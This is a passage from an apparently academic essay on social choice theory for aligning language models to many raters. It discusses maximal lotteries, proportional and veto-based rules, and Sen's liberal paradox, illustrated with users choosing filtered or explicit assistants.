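In the ten-rater example, A beats any other response 70% of the time, so a model that sometimes produces something else loses more often than it wins against a model that always produces A. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its weight on A and leaves each minority rater with 1. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. A maximal lottery gives probability one to any response that beats every other head to head (a Condorcet winner), and divides the probability only when there is no such response. If three raters rank red, green and blue in a cycle, so that each colour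 beats one of the others and loses to the other, each colour gets a third.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that this conflicts with proportional shares: no rule can always choose a Condorcet winner with certainty and also guarantee every group's favourite some probability. The conflict arises even with two responses, if a minority prefers the less popular one. The paper therefore adds a setting that gradually moves its algorithm toward the majority's choice. At the extreme, the result in the ten-rater example is again A.

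One advantage of maximal lotteries is that they still choose A when a paraphrase of D is added, whereas Borda switches from A to C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions. In *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, Maura Rivero (2025) argues that developers should openly choose an aggregation rule for such properties, and considers it a defect of RLHF that majorities can lose.

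Whether that is a defect depends on the case. In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 2,048 comparisons from five simulated raters. Two ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF produced red nearly every time, and a method that approximates maximal lotteries produced blue. The researchers treat red as a failure because three of the five raters prefer blue. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two raters rank blue last, so the minority has more reason to want standard RLHF.

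### Proportional lotteries waste utility

Random dictatorship never produces D, which every rater likes less than C. Each response it can produce is efficient, so the lottery is efficient ex post, meaning after the draw. A lottery is efficient ex ante, meaning before the draw, if no other lottery raises some rater's expected utility without lowering another's. Random dictatorship gives each majority rater an expected utility of $0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6$ and each minority rater $0.7\times1+0.3\times9=3.4$. A lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C gives each majority rater the same 7.6 but each minority rater 5.0, so random dictatorship is not efficient ex ante.

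Ex ante efficiency matters here because the model draws again each time someone uses it. A minority rater who asks a thousand questions like this one will average close to 3.4, but could have averaged 5.0 without making anyone else worse off.

Changing the shares doesn't fix this. One A and one B give a majority rater 12 and a minority rater 10, while two Cs give them 14 and 12. If a lottery gives A and B each a probability of at least $q$, moving $q$ from each of them to C raises every rater's expected utility by $2q$. Population-proportional alignment requires both A and B to have some probability, however small $\alpha$ is, so every lottery that satisfies the axiom in this example is inefficient before the draw. A model that always gives C provides everyone with a utility of at least 6, but it violates the axiom at every $\alpha$ because C is nobody's first choice.

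The conflict depends on how much raters value the compromise. If C were worth 5 to every rater and D were worth 4, the rankings would stay the same, but random dictatorship would be efficient before the draw too. An algorithm given only comparisons can't distinguish that case from the original. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* acknowledges that its notion of proportionality ignores preferences below a rater's first choice, and leaves them to future work.

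The same paper proves that its algorithm satisfies what it calls "Pareto efficiency", which requires only that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response is at least as likely. Random dictatorship meets this condition because it gives C and D probability zero. These lotteries show that the condition is weaker than either kind of efficiency above.

| Lottery | Majority | Minority | Preferred response at least as likely | Efficient after the draw | Efficient before the draw |
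|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, 25% each | 6.25 | 5.25 | Yes | No | No |
| A 70%, B 30% | 7.6 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 54%, B 23%, C 23% | 7.5 | 4.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 20%, C 80% | 7.6 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always A | 10 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper's algorithm gives probability zero to any response that loses unanimously to another, which is more than the paper's own condition requires. But the raters could still all do better, though a reader who sees "Pareto efficiency" in a list of proven properties might assume otherwise. Anyone comparing methods has to check which guarantee the term refers to.

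A developer who can estimate utilities could keep the idea of proportionality without the waste by treating random dictatorship as a fair starting point and looking for improvements that everyone accepts. Every mixture of A and C that selects A between 20% and 52% of the time leaves both groups at least as well off as random dictatorship does. The minority's size then determines the minimum utility it is guaranteed, rather than how often it gets B. The developer still needs another principle, such as maximizing the Nash product, to choose within that range.

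### A share of the vetoes

A proportional lottery gives the minority its favourite response some of the time, but the minority still gets its least favourite response 70% of the time. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that instead lets each group block a share of the options. A coalition with a share $s$ of the raters blocks an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction $1-s$ of the options to it. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition blocks.

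In the ten-rater example, the three minority raters block A because they all prefer B, C and D to it. Those are 75% of the options, and the three raters need more than 70%. The seven majority raters need more than 30%, and they block B because they prefer the other 75% of the options to it. All ten raters together block D because they prefer C. The majority can't block C because they prefer only A to it, which is 25% of the options. The minority can't block C either, so C is the only response left.

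This outcome is better for the minority than any of the lotteries above, and the rule needs only rankings. But the outcome depends heavily on the list of options. If the minority had two raters in ten instead of three, it would have to prefer more than 80% of the options to A to block it, and three of the four options is only 75%. The majority could then block C, leaving only A. With four options, a group needs more than a quarter of the raters to block anything, whereas random dictatorship gives even one rater in ten a tenth of the probability.

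Copies are an even bigger problem. Suppose we add a paraphrase of A that every rater places just below A. The minority now prefers three of the five options to A, or 60%, which is no longer enough to block A. The majority prefers two of the five to C, or 40%, which is now enough to block C. Only A survives, although no rater has changed their mind. Whoever writes the candidate responses can therefore defeat the minority's veto by including near-copies of the majority's favourite.

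### Vetoes over whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the veto to policies instead of a list of options. A policy specifies how likely an AI system is to take each action in each situation. Because there are infinitely many policies, the paper measures a set of policies by its volume, and a coalition can veto a share of the total volume equal to its share of the people. For a single prompt, the policies are all the lotteries over the available responses.

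A proof by Chaudhury and others for a different learning problem carries over to show that some policy always survives, and it gives a procedure for finding one. With $n$ people, each person in turn removes the policies they like least, cutting off slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. The cuts add up to less than the original volume, so some policies always remain. Finding each cut takes a binary search with repeated volume estimates, and the total time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

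The procedure then picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility. This policy is Pareto efficient because any policy that made someone better off and nobody worse off would also have survived every cut and would have a higher total. Since people judge policies by their expected results, the chosen policy is efficient before the draw, which proportional lotteries are not.

In the ten-rater example, the minority can block any lottery over the four responses that is worth less than about 4.6 to it, and the majority can block any worth less than about 6.9. The efficient lotteries that remain range from one that almost always selects C to a mixture of 27% A and 73% C. If the cuts use up nearly all the volume, the result is the lottery that almost always selects C when the majority goes first, and the mixture with A when the minority does. Going first is a disadvantage because an early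 cut may remove policies that other people would have removed anyway.

The veto thus guarantees the minority at least 4.6, compared with 3.4 from random dictatorship. But the method requires everyone's utilities for every action, up to a change of scale, and Alamdari and colleagues assume that someone has already learned these accurately. Their experiments, which test other rules, use a simulated system that monitors five warehouses. A language model's policies cover far more situations and responses.

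Quantile fairness, one of the rules they test, scores a policy for each person by the fraction of all policies that person likes less, then picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. There is always a policy that gives everyone a score above about 37%. In the ten-rater example, the rule picks C, which every rater prefers to about 72% of lotteries. Like maximin, the rule is not proportional, because it ignores how many people are on each side.

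### Letting raters mark what they can't accept

Because rankings don't record strength of preference, a veto based on them can block options nobody seriously objects to. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank the options and mark which ones they accept. The output is a list of the options with collective consent, which may be all of them or none. A separate step then chooses among the options on the list.

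Their disapproval veto core keeps Moulin's rule but lets people help block only the options they find unacceptable. Suppose the minority finds only A unacceptable and the majority only B. A and B are blocked as before, and C and D pass. If we add the paraphrase of A, the majority can no longer use it to block C, because they accept C. But A passes again, because the minority still falls short of the 70% it needs to block it.

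Dong and colleagues prefer the approval-weighted veto core, a variant that divides a coalition's size by the number of people who accept the option rather than by the total number of people. A coalition of $s$ people out of $n$ can then always rule out a share $s/(n-s)$ of the options, as long as it isn't a majority. Three raters in ten can rule out 43% instead of 30%, which is enough to keep A off the list after one paraphrase but not after two. The variant also requires at least half the raters to accept an option.

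The difference matters if raters are strict. If each accepts only their favourite, the disapproval veto core passes only C, which no rater finds acceptable, while the approval-weighted version passes nothing. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in CoVal, a dataset in which people ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag any as unacceptable. On 52 prompts, the disapproval veto core passed a response that fewer than half the people accepted, which the approval-weighted version never did.

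Requiring only majority acceptance has the opposite weakness. On 50 of the 319 prompts, it passed a response that a united minority could have blocked with its proportional share of vetoes. This is evidence that minorities like the one in the ten-rater example occur in practice, although it doesn't show how badly those responses would have affected anyone.

Vetoes don't always lead to deadlock. On 175 of the prompts, at least one response was acceptable to everyone who judged it. Flagging was optional, however, so an unflagged response may reflect indifference or haste as well as acceptance. Dong and colleagues argue that when a response acceptable to everyone exists, society should withhold consent from any response that isn't, and they add a step to enforce this.

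Collective consent doesn't guarantee efficiency. When each group rejects only the other's favourite, D stays on the list because everyone accepts it, even though all ten raters prefer C. The additional step doesn't remove D. The developer has to apply the Pareto condition when choosing from the list.

The rules also depend on honest answers. If the seven majority raters falsely mark B, C and D as unacceptable, the approval-weighted version blocks all three, the minority blocks A, and nothing passes. The outcome then depends on the default, as it does under a unanimity rule. If the default is what the model produced before, and that was A, the majority has an incentive to give these false answers.

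## Sen's liberal paradox applied to raters

The rules described so far count a rater's preferences whatever they are about. A rater's dislike of the answers another person gets from their assistant counts as much as the rater's wishes about their own assistant. Many people would object that nobody else's preferences should settle matters that are a person's own business. Even a tiny guarantee that people can decide such matters for themselves can conflict with the Pareto condition.

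### Three conditions that can't all hold

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your home and most of your neighbours want them white, a vote would give you white walls. Sen defined a very weak version of the freedom that such a vote takes away, and asked what other conditions a society could satisfy alongside it. He required three things of any method that turns people's preferences into a social ranking.

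The method has to work for every preference profile, meet the Pareto condition and satisfy minimal liberalism, which means that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. Someone is decisive over $x$ and $y$ if, whenever that person ranks one above the other, society ranks them the same way, regardless of what everyone else prefers. Sen had in mind pairs that differ only in something personal, such as the colour of that person's walls. The profiles the method has to handle include those in which people have views about each other's walls.

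A society could satisfy minimal liberalism by letting two people choose their own wall colour and giving nobody any other freedom. But at least two people must have rights before those rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. If only one person had a right, the method could copy that person's entire ranking. This would respect the right and every unanimous preference, because that person would share it.

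Sen proved that no method meets all three conditions. His proof requires only that the social ranking have no cycles, which would leave no best option, so the result holds even if the ranking isn't transitive. The proof also doesn't use independence from other alternatives, as *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes when comparing Sen's theorem with Arrow's. Giving up independence, as Borda does, therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility.

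### One copy of a novel

Sen's example involves two people, whom *Aggregation* calls Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks nobody should read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

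Prude seems entitled to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, and prefers that nobody read it. Lewd seems entitled to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, and prefers to read it. Respecting both rights puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto condition puts the bottom option above the top one. The ranking is now circular, and whichever option society chooses, one of the two rights or the Pareto condition rules it out.

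The same thing can happen with any two rights, in a group of any size. Suppose one person is decisive over $x$ and $y$ and another is decisive over $z$ and $w$, where all four options are different. The method has to handle a profile in which the first of these people ranks them $w,x,y,z$, the other ranks them $y,z,w,x$, and everyone else also prefers $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$. Then

$$x\succ y\ \text{(right)},\qquad y\succ z\ \text{(unanimous)},\qquad z\succ w\ \text{(right)},\qquad w\succ x\ \text{(unanimous)},$$

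where $\succ$ means that society ranks the option on the left higher. This is another circle. If the two pairs share an option, a circle of three like the one in the book example does the same job. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they only have to disagree about it.

The two people in the book example disagree about both personal choices, so majority voting would produce a tie on each. Their rights alone give a consistent ranking: "Lewd reads it", "nobody reads it", "Prude reads it". The contradiction appears only when society must also follow their unanimous preference. The Pareto condition can therefore force society to override a person's say over their own affairs, which people had criticized majority voting for doing.

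This weakens the main argument for the Pareto condition, which is that when a group follows a unanimous preference, nobody can complain that it took someone else's side. That holds for the choice between "Prude reads it" and "Lewd reads it". But if society makes Prude read the book, Prude can complain that nobody had to read it, and that whether to read it was Prude's decision.

The Borda count, which idealised training follows, leads to exactly this complaint. It gives "Prude reads it" three points, "nobody reads it" two and "Lewd reads it" one, so it picks the one option that Prude's right rules out.

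### Mishra's impossibility claim

In 2023, Abhilash Mishra applied these ideas from social choice theory to RLHF. He argued that no unique voting protocol can universally align AI systems through a democratic process, and that aligning a model with everyone's values will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. He concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. He recommended requiring developers to disclose their voting rules, and building models for narrower groups of users.

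The example he printed to illustrate the conflict with private preferences contains no conflict. It has three outputs and two raters, A and B (unrelated to responses A and B in the ten-rater example). Rater A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer output 3 to output 1, so the Pareto condition puts 3 above 1. The example then makes rater B decisive twice and rater A not at all, so rater B's own ranking satisfies every demand. Minimal liberalism requires two decisive raters to rule out this solution, and the example has only one.

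The illustration works if rater B's ranking is changed to 1, 2, 3, with rater A deciding between 1 and 3 and rater B deciding between 2 and 3. Rater A then puts 3 above 1, rater B puts 2 above 3, and both prefer 1 to 2, so the combined ranking is a cycle. The printed rankings also work if rater A decides between 1 and 2 and rater B decides between 2 and 3. The mistake is in the illustration and doesn't affect Sen's theorem.

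Mishra's conclusion has a more serious problem, because "always" is much stronger than what Sen proved. Sen proved that for every method there is *some* preference profile on which the method breaks one of his conditions. On many other profiles, the method may satisfy all of them. The theorem also doesn't determine which condition fails. A developer who always lets the two rights prevail will never violate either one, but will sometimes choose an outcome that everybody likes less than another. So Mishra can conclude from Sen only that a developer can't promise to respect both private choices and unanimous preferences whatever the raters want.

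*Mission Impossible*, a later paper about moral alignment, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion from ordinary disagreement. It argues that, except in degenerate cases, no single policy can satisfy groups that hold coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same context. If one group thinks an assistant must answer a question and another thinks it must refuse, any policy will disappoint somebody. The paper adds that stronger disagreements can make aggregation produce a policy misaligned with every group. For example, a model that refused half the time as a compromise would act against each group's judgment half the time. The paper gives good reason to doubt that one model can suit everyone. Its argument differs from Sen's in not needing anyone to have rights, so it applies even if all the raters regard the question as a public one.

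### Is a shared response anyone's private business?

Sen's condition is attractive only when the options differ in something personal, but the theorem doesn't require this and applies to any pairs of options. *Single-crossing dominance* illustrates this with state surveillance. Letting people choose their own wallpaper is sensible, but when the options are surveillance policies, minimal liberalism would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of what the state does to everyone.

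A response that a single model gives to all its users is more like a surveillance policy than a choice of wallpaper. If one of the minority raters in the ten-rater example were decisive over A and C, that rater would choose C for all ten people, and each majority rater would lose 3 points. The rater might have a strong case for C on grounds of fairness, but not on grounds of privacy, because the other nine raters receive the same response. When a developer overrules a rater's view about a shared output, the rater has lost a vote. That may be unjust, but Mishra's term "private ethical preferences" doesn't describe the rater's view well.

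What an assistant tells a person in their own conversation is a better candidate for a private matter, though there are exceptions. *Aggregation* calls a preference nosy if the person cares about outcomes that affect others, and its examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions or someone else's personal data. But bomb-building instructions endanger the people around the user, and leaked data harms whoever it is about, so neither is within the user's private sphere and people who object aren't meddling. Other examples, such as wanting to protect people from their own choices, are closer to what Sen had in mind. For Sen's paradox, it is more useful to call a preference nosy only if it concerns what happens inside someone else's private sphere.

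*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) suggests a formal way to draw that boundary. Give each person $i$ a separate world $W_i$, and let the whole world be the product of these, so that it records the state of every person's world:

$$W=\prod_i W_i.$$

An action is private if it changes only the world of the person who takes it. In the paper's example, Aditi's walk to a shop to buy ice cream is private if we count only her pleasure, but not if we also count the worry of her mother, who doesn't know where she is. If we counted everybody's distress in this way, nothing would be private, because even the colour of your walls would be part of the world of anyone it upset. So before a developer can give users rights over their assistants, someone has to decide which effects on other people count, and comparisons between responses can't settle that.

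Sen's example fails the test because there is only one copy of the book, so if Prude reads it, Lewd can't. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the conflict comes from two people wanting control of the same object.

### Two people with separate assistants

Suppose Ann and Ben each have their own assistant, which can be explicit (e) or filtered (f). Ann's setting is written first, so fe means Ann's assistant is filtered and Ben's is explicit. Neither person's setting affects what the other's assistant can do. Ann ranks the four outcomes ff, ef, fe, ee, and Ben ranks them ee, ef, fe, ff.

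Ann thinks explicit material is bad for people and worries about Ben more than herself. Ben likes explicit material and thinks that Ann, who is sheltered, needs it more than he does. If each controls their own assistant, Ann will choose the filter whatever Ben does, because she prefers ff to ef and fe to ee. Ben will choose explicit answers whatever Ann does, because he prefers ee to ef and fe to ff. Their rights therefore lead to fe, in which each has the assistant they want for themselves, but both prefer ef, in which Ann gets explicit answers and Ben gets the filter.

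| Outcome | Ann's assistant | Ben's assistant | Why a developer can't choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ee | Explicit | Explicit | Ann has the right to switch to fe, which she prefers |
| ef | Explicit | Filtered | Ann has the right to switch to ff and Ben to ee, which they prefer |
| fe | Filtered | Explicit | Ann and Ben both prefer ef |
| ff | Filtered | Filtered | Ben has the right to switch to fe, which he prefers |

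So the conflict can arise even when people don't share an object. It has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a best choice whatever the other does, but both would be happier if both chose differently.

The voting rules from earlier sections don't rank the outcome of free choice first here. The Borda scores are 4 for ef, 3 each for ee and ff, and 2 for fe, so the outcome of free choice comes last, and the one in which neither person has the assistant they would choose comes first. Suppose Ann loses 1 point if her own assistant is explicit and 2 if Ben's is, while Ben gains 1 point if his own is explicit and 2 if Ann's is. These utilities match their rankings, and their sum is highest for ef and lowest for fe. Switching to a fairer welfare function doesn't help, because every function that meets the Pareto condition ranks ef above fe.

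With additive utilities like these, the conflict arises only if Ann and Ben each care more about the other's assistant than about their own. If Ann lost 2 points for an explicit assistant of her own and only 1 for Ben's, she would prefer fe to ef, and the unanimous preference would disappear. If neither cared about the other's assistant at all, giving each person the setting they want would satisfy both.

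Stronger rights can lead to a contradiction even without the Pareto condition, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974. Suppose instead that Ann wants her setting to match Ben's, Ben wants his to differ from Ann's, and each always has the final say over their own. Starting from ee, Ben switches to get ef. Ann then switches to match him, which gives ff. Ben switches again, which gives fe, and Ann's next switch returns them to ee. This circle arises because each person has a right over two pairs of outcomes, one for each setting the other might choose. Sen's condition requires a right over only one pair each, and two such rights can't produce a circle by themselves unless they cover the same pair. The original Ann and Ben case therefore needs the Pareto condition to produce a contradiction.

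### One assistant for both of them

Now suppose the developer offers everybody the same model with the same setting, so only the outcomes ee and ff are possible. Ann prefers ff and Ben prefers ee, so they have no unanimous preference and both outcomes are efficient. Neither can exercise a right over their own assistant, because neither setting can change without the other. Either choice by the developer gives one of them an assistant they don't want.

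This is closer to the situation Mishra describes, in which many raters train one model. Ann or Ben loses because they have to share a model, not because of the Pareto condition. One model can avoid this if its responses depend on who is asking, but Ann and Ben then effectively have separate assistants, and Sen's conflict is possible again.

Ordinary training data doesn't contain the information that produces the paradox. If a developer shows Ann and Ben an explicit response and a filtered one, Ann picks the filtered response and Ben picks the explicit one. The developer records an even split, but two people with no interest in each other's assistants could produce the same split. Ann and Ben's unanimous preference for ef over fe can't appear in the data, because nobody asked them who should receive which response. Sen's conflict would appear if the developer asked raters to judge rules about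 who receives what, such as whether users may turn off a filter, or which users may.

Even so, raters may have such rules in mind when they compare responses. Ann might pick the filtered response because she wants it herself or because she doesn't want anyone to see the other one, and the developer can't tell which. In social choice terms, the comparison mixes her private preferences with her nosy ones.

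*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives examples of these wishes in respondents' own words. Some respondents attach conditions that leave other users free to choose, such as the one who wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Others name things AI should never do. One wants it never to refuse to discuss a topic, and another wants it never to recommend anything underhanded, unfair or illegal. If these two mean everybody's assistant, each has a preference about what the other's may say. But they may be describing only the assistant they want for themselves, and we can't tell from either statement whether the person cares more about other people's assistants than about their own.

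### From possible profiles to actual raters

Sen's conditions must hold for every profile a method might face, so one bad profile is enough to prove the theorem. In the book example, each person can rank the three options in six ways, which gives 36 possible profiles, and only two of them lead to a contradiction. One is Sen's, and the other is its mirror image, in which Lewd most wants nobody to read the book and Prude most wants Lewd to read it. This count doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs, because real preferences aren't spread evenly over the 36 profiles. The bad profiles could be more common than 2 in 36 if prudishness and nosiness tend to go together, and much rarer if most people care little about what others read.

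Unanimous preference, which the contradiction requires, is also harder to get in larger groups. Suppose a third user, Cara, cares only about her own assistant and already has the setting she wants. She is indifferent between ef and fe, so the Pareto condition no longer applies, and the developer can let Ann and Ben choose for themselves without violating it. The result, fe, still isn't efficient, because switching to ef would please Ann and Ben and leave Cara no worse off. But if even one user among a million preferred, however slightly, that people have the assistants they chose, fe would be efficient too.

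This might not reassure someone who cares about freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if others could interfere with them at will, even if they never do. The paper argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox, and that republicans can't easily escape it by restricting which preferences people may have. On Pettit's account, if Ben keeps his explicit assistant only because Cara happens to break the unanimity, he doesn't have secure control over it. A developer who regards that control as a right therefore has a reason to decide in advance whether it takes priority over a unanimous preference, even if the conflict is rare.

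The theorem has even less to do with minorities. Ann and Ben are one person each, so no smaller group loses to a larger one, whichever condition the developer gives up. In the ten-rater example, the minority would lose under standard training even if no rater had a nosy preference. Rules such as maximin avoid that loss by choosing C.

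## Ways out of the paradox: rights, discounted preferences and personalised models

Under Sen's theorem, a developer must give up at least one of the Pareto condition, minimal liberalism, and the requirement that one method handle every preference profile. In the Ann and Ben case, letting each person control their own assistant leads to fe (Ann filtered, Ben explicit), although both prefer ef (Ann explicit, Ben filtered). Anyone who proposes a way out has to choose one of these outcomes or explain why neither should be chosen.

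### Rights that people can trade away

In 1974 Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto condition and weakening individual rights, drawing on a tradition of free contract in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. Ann has a right to switch from ef to ff, but Ben could then use his own right to switch from ff to fe, which Ann likes less than ef. Since using her right could leave her worse off, Gibbard's rule treats it as waived. Ben's right to switch from ef to ee is waived too, because Ann could then switch to fe, which he also likes less than ef. No remaining right rules out ef, and both prefer it to fe, so the rule selects ef. Gibbard proved that some method can respect rights of this kind, meet the Pareto condition and handle every profile of preferences.

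His own example concerned the colour of two people's bedroom walls, and their rankings had the same pattern as Ann's and Ben's. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of his papers, Suzumura (2007) found the solution hard to accept because each person ends up with a colour they dislike, whatever colour the other has.

That objection would be weaker if Ann and Ben had agreed to a swap, but Gibbard's rule involves no agreement. It infers the waiver from their rankings, so Ann's assistant could become explicit without anyone asking her. A developer could instead let the two make the deal themselves, so that they actually consent to it. The developer would then have to enforce the deal, because each of them would gain by switching back while the other kept to it.

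The rule also makes a right depend on which options are available. Suppose the developer withdraws fe, which wasn't going to win. Ann can now switch from ef to ff without fearing Ben's reply, so her right stands again, and so does Ben's right to switch to ee. These rights rule out ef and leave ff and ee. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, proved that Gibbard's method has this defect in general and concluded that it makes justice depend on which options are feasible.

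Karni also used another of Gibbard's examples to show that people can exploit the rule by lying. Edwin would most like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge, who will go along with whatever she wants. If everyone is honest, both stay single. But if Angelina claims to prefer the judge to staying single, Edwin's right to refuse her would lead to the outcome he likes least, so the rule waives his right and he has to marry her. Edwin could bluff in return by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself, and then she marries the judge unless she backs down. Karni doubted that an outcome reached through threats and cheating could count as just.

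Jerry Kelly tried to improve the rule by having people waive a right only if using it could leave them strictly worse off, not merely no better off. Suzumura proved that no method can satisfy this version for every profile, even without the Pareto condition. In Gibbard's case, Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to differ from her. If each finds the two ways of failing equally bad, neither waives a right, and their rights rule out all four outcomes.

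### Suspending a meddler's rights

In 1975 Blau proposed suspending rights when people's preferences are meddlesome. A meddler cares more about opposing someone else's choice in that person's own sphere than about the choice in their own. Blau's comparison needs only rankings. Ann ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, ff, ef, fe, ee. With Ben filtered, her own filter moves her from second place to first. With Ann filtered, Ben's filter moves her from third place to first. The second move includes the first, so Ann is a meddler, and Ben is one by the same test.

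With both rights suspended, only the Pareto condition remains. It rules out fe but permits ef, ee and ff, so the developer needs another rule to choose among them, such as the Borda count, which would pick ef.

This gives up minimal liberalism in exactly the cases that cause trouble, but it strangely takes away Ben's control of his own assistant because of his opinion about Ann's. If the opinion is the problem, the developer could ignore it and leave his right intact. The penalty also falls only on people who admit to caring about others' assistants, which rewards those who keep quiet. *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, which weakens rights differently, concedes that its own solutions have deficiencies too and that we must judge which deficiencies are the least crippling.

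Suzumura's own condition is more relevant to minorities. It lets a person's right prevail unless the alternative would be at least as good for whoever is worst off. He proved that rights limited in this way are compatible with the Pareto condition. With the utilities used earlier, Ann only loses points and Ben only gains them, so she is never better off than he is. Ben therefore loses his rights, Ann keeps hers, and the result is ff. If we add 10 to all of Ann's utilities, Ben becomes the worse-off person and the result is ee.

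So the worse-off person controls both assistants. That might be good for somebody who is badly off, but it isn't a right over one's own affairs. Like maximin, it requires comparing people's levels of welfare.

### Rights as moves a person may make

Each of these proposals, like Sen's theorem, defines a right through rankings of complete outcomes. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that exercising rights instead fixes certain features of the world, and collective choice is limited to what is left. Ann uses her right to put a filter on her assistant, and Ben uses his to choose an explicit setting for his own. That leaves only fe, so there is nothing left to decide by social ranking. Suzumura credits this observation with inspiring several later accounts that describe rights in game-theoretic terms, as lists of moves each person may make.

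Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed one such account in a 1992 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's collection. They imagine a conformist and a nonconformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist's favourite outcome is for both to wear white, and his worst is to wear white while the other wears blue. Neither knows the other's preferences or choice, so each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst outcome. The conformist therefore wears blue and the nonconformist wears white.

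The conformist would have preferred both of them to wear white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in his own shirt. If he has a right in Sen's sense over that pair of outcomes, the result violates it. But he picked his own shirt and nobody interfered. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conclude that the right to choose a shirt is the freedom to choose it, whatever the combined result.

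For assistants, this seems closer to what people mean by control. A developer can check whether Ann's filter stays on when she turns it on, without knowing how she ranks every combination of her setting with other people's. But fe is still inefficient under this account, because Ann and Ben both prefer ef. The three authors believe the conflict with the Pareto condition persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights. A developer who takes this route stops applying the condition to outcomes that people's own choices have already excluded, and so accepts an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative, which was Kaplow and Shavell's objection to non-welfarist principles.

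Ann and Ben could still reach ef through free choice if each could predict how the other would respond. In an earlier paper, Suzumura applied a theory of this mutual prediction to rankings like theirs and found that both fe and ef can be stable. Ann accepts an explicit assistant because she expects Ben to drop his filter if she doesn't. Two members of a household might predict each other this well, but strangers who use the same commercial product can't see each other's settings.

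### Which preferences should count

Sen himself blamed the Pareto condition for the paradox. In 1976 he distinguished between a person's preferences and those the person wants a collective decision to count. He called people liberal if they want their preferences counted only when these fit with everyone's choices about their own affairs. Liberals don't have to give up their preferences about their own affairs. The Pareto condition then applies only to the preferences people want counted.

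If Ann is liberal in this sense, she still thinks Ben would be better off with a filter, but she doesn't want that opinion to decide what his assistant may tell him. Her preference for ef over fe rests on that opinion, so she withdraws that preference. The counted preferences for ef over fe are then no longer unanimous, and fe wins. The same reasoning gives Lewd the book in the case of the novel. Sen proved that one liberal is enough, however large the group, because a unanimous preference needs everybody.

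If nobody is liberal, though, the paradox remains. The outcome can also depend on which person is liberal, as Suzumura finds in Blau's case of two meddlers. And Ben, who isn't liberal, might complain that he and Ann both preferred ef. But Ann asked the developer not to count her preference for ef.

Other writers would exclude such preferences whether or not people agree. Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because how well some people fare then depends on how much others approve of them. Suppose three raters in ten ask about their religion's rituals, and each gains 2 points from a full answer. The other seven never ask, but each loses 1 point if the model answers, because they disapprove. Refusing then wins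 by 7 points to 6, but if external preferences are excluded, answering wins by 6 to 0. Excluding them in the Ann and Ben case moves fe from the lowest sum to the highest.

Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted input filters, which remove some preferences before aggregation, with output filters, such as rights, which forbid certain results.

Dworkin's category is much broader than nosy preferences, and a filter that removed the whole category could hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose three of the seven majority raters in the ten-rater example choose C over A because they want the minority to do well. C then wins by six votes to four. If the developer counts only what raters want for themselves, A wins by seven to three.

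Some objections to what other people receive also deserve weight, because answers such as bomb-building instructions are dangerous. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences a system should learn from, lists three grounds that may justify overriding a user's choice: the choice harms third parties, the user formed it under poor conditions such as fatigue, or many such choices add up to a collective harm. Its main example is an assistant that helps scientists review papers. If a reviewer likes to be harsh, an assistant that serves this preference helps them write harsh reviews more efficiently, which harms the scientists whose papers they review.

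These grounds are a reason to ask why a rater objects, not just whether the objection concerns someone else. Harm to a third party should count according to how bad and how likely it is, not according to how many raters disapprove. Harm and disapproval are hard to separate in practice, because Ann sincerely believes that explicit material harms Ben. But Ben is the user, not a third party, and he disagrees with her about his own good. The Stanford chapter also warns that an assistant that enforces community standards may impose the dominant group's norms and "correct away" the voices of underrepresented reviewers.

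### What a developer would build

| Proposal | Result for Ann and Ben | Corresponding design |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard: people can trade rights | ef | Settings that users can bind themselves to exchange |
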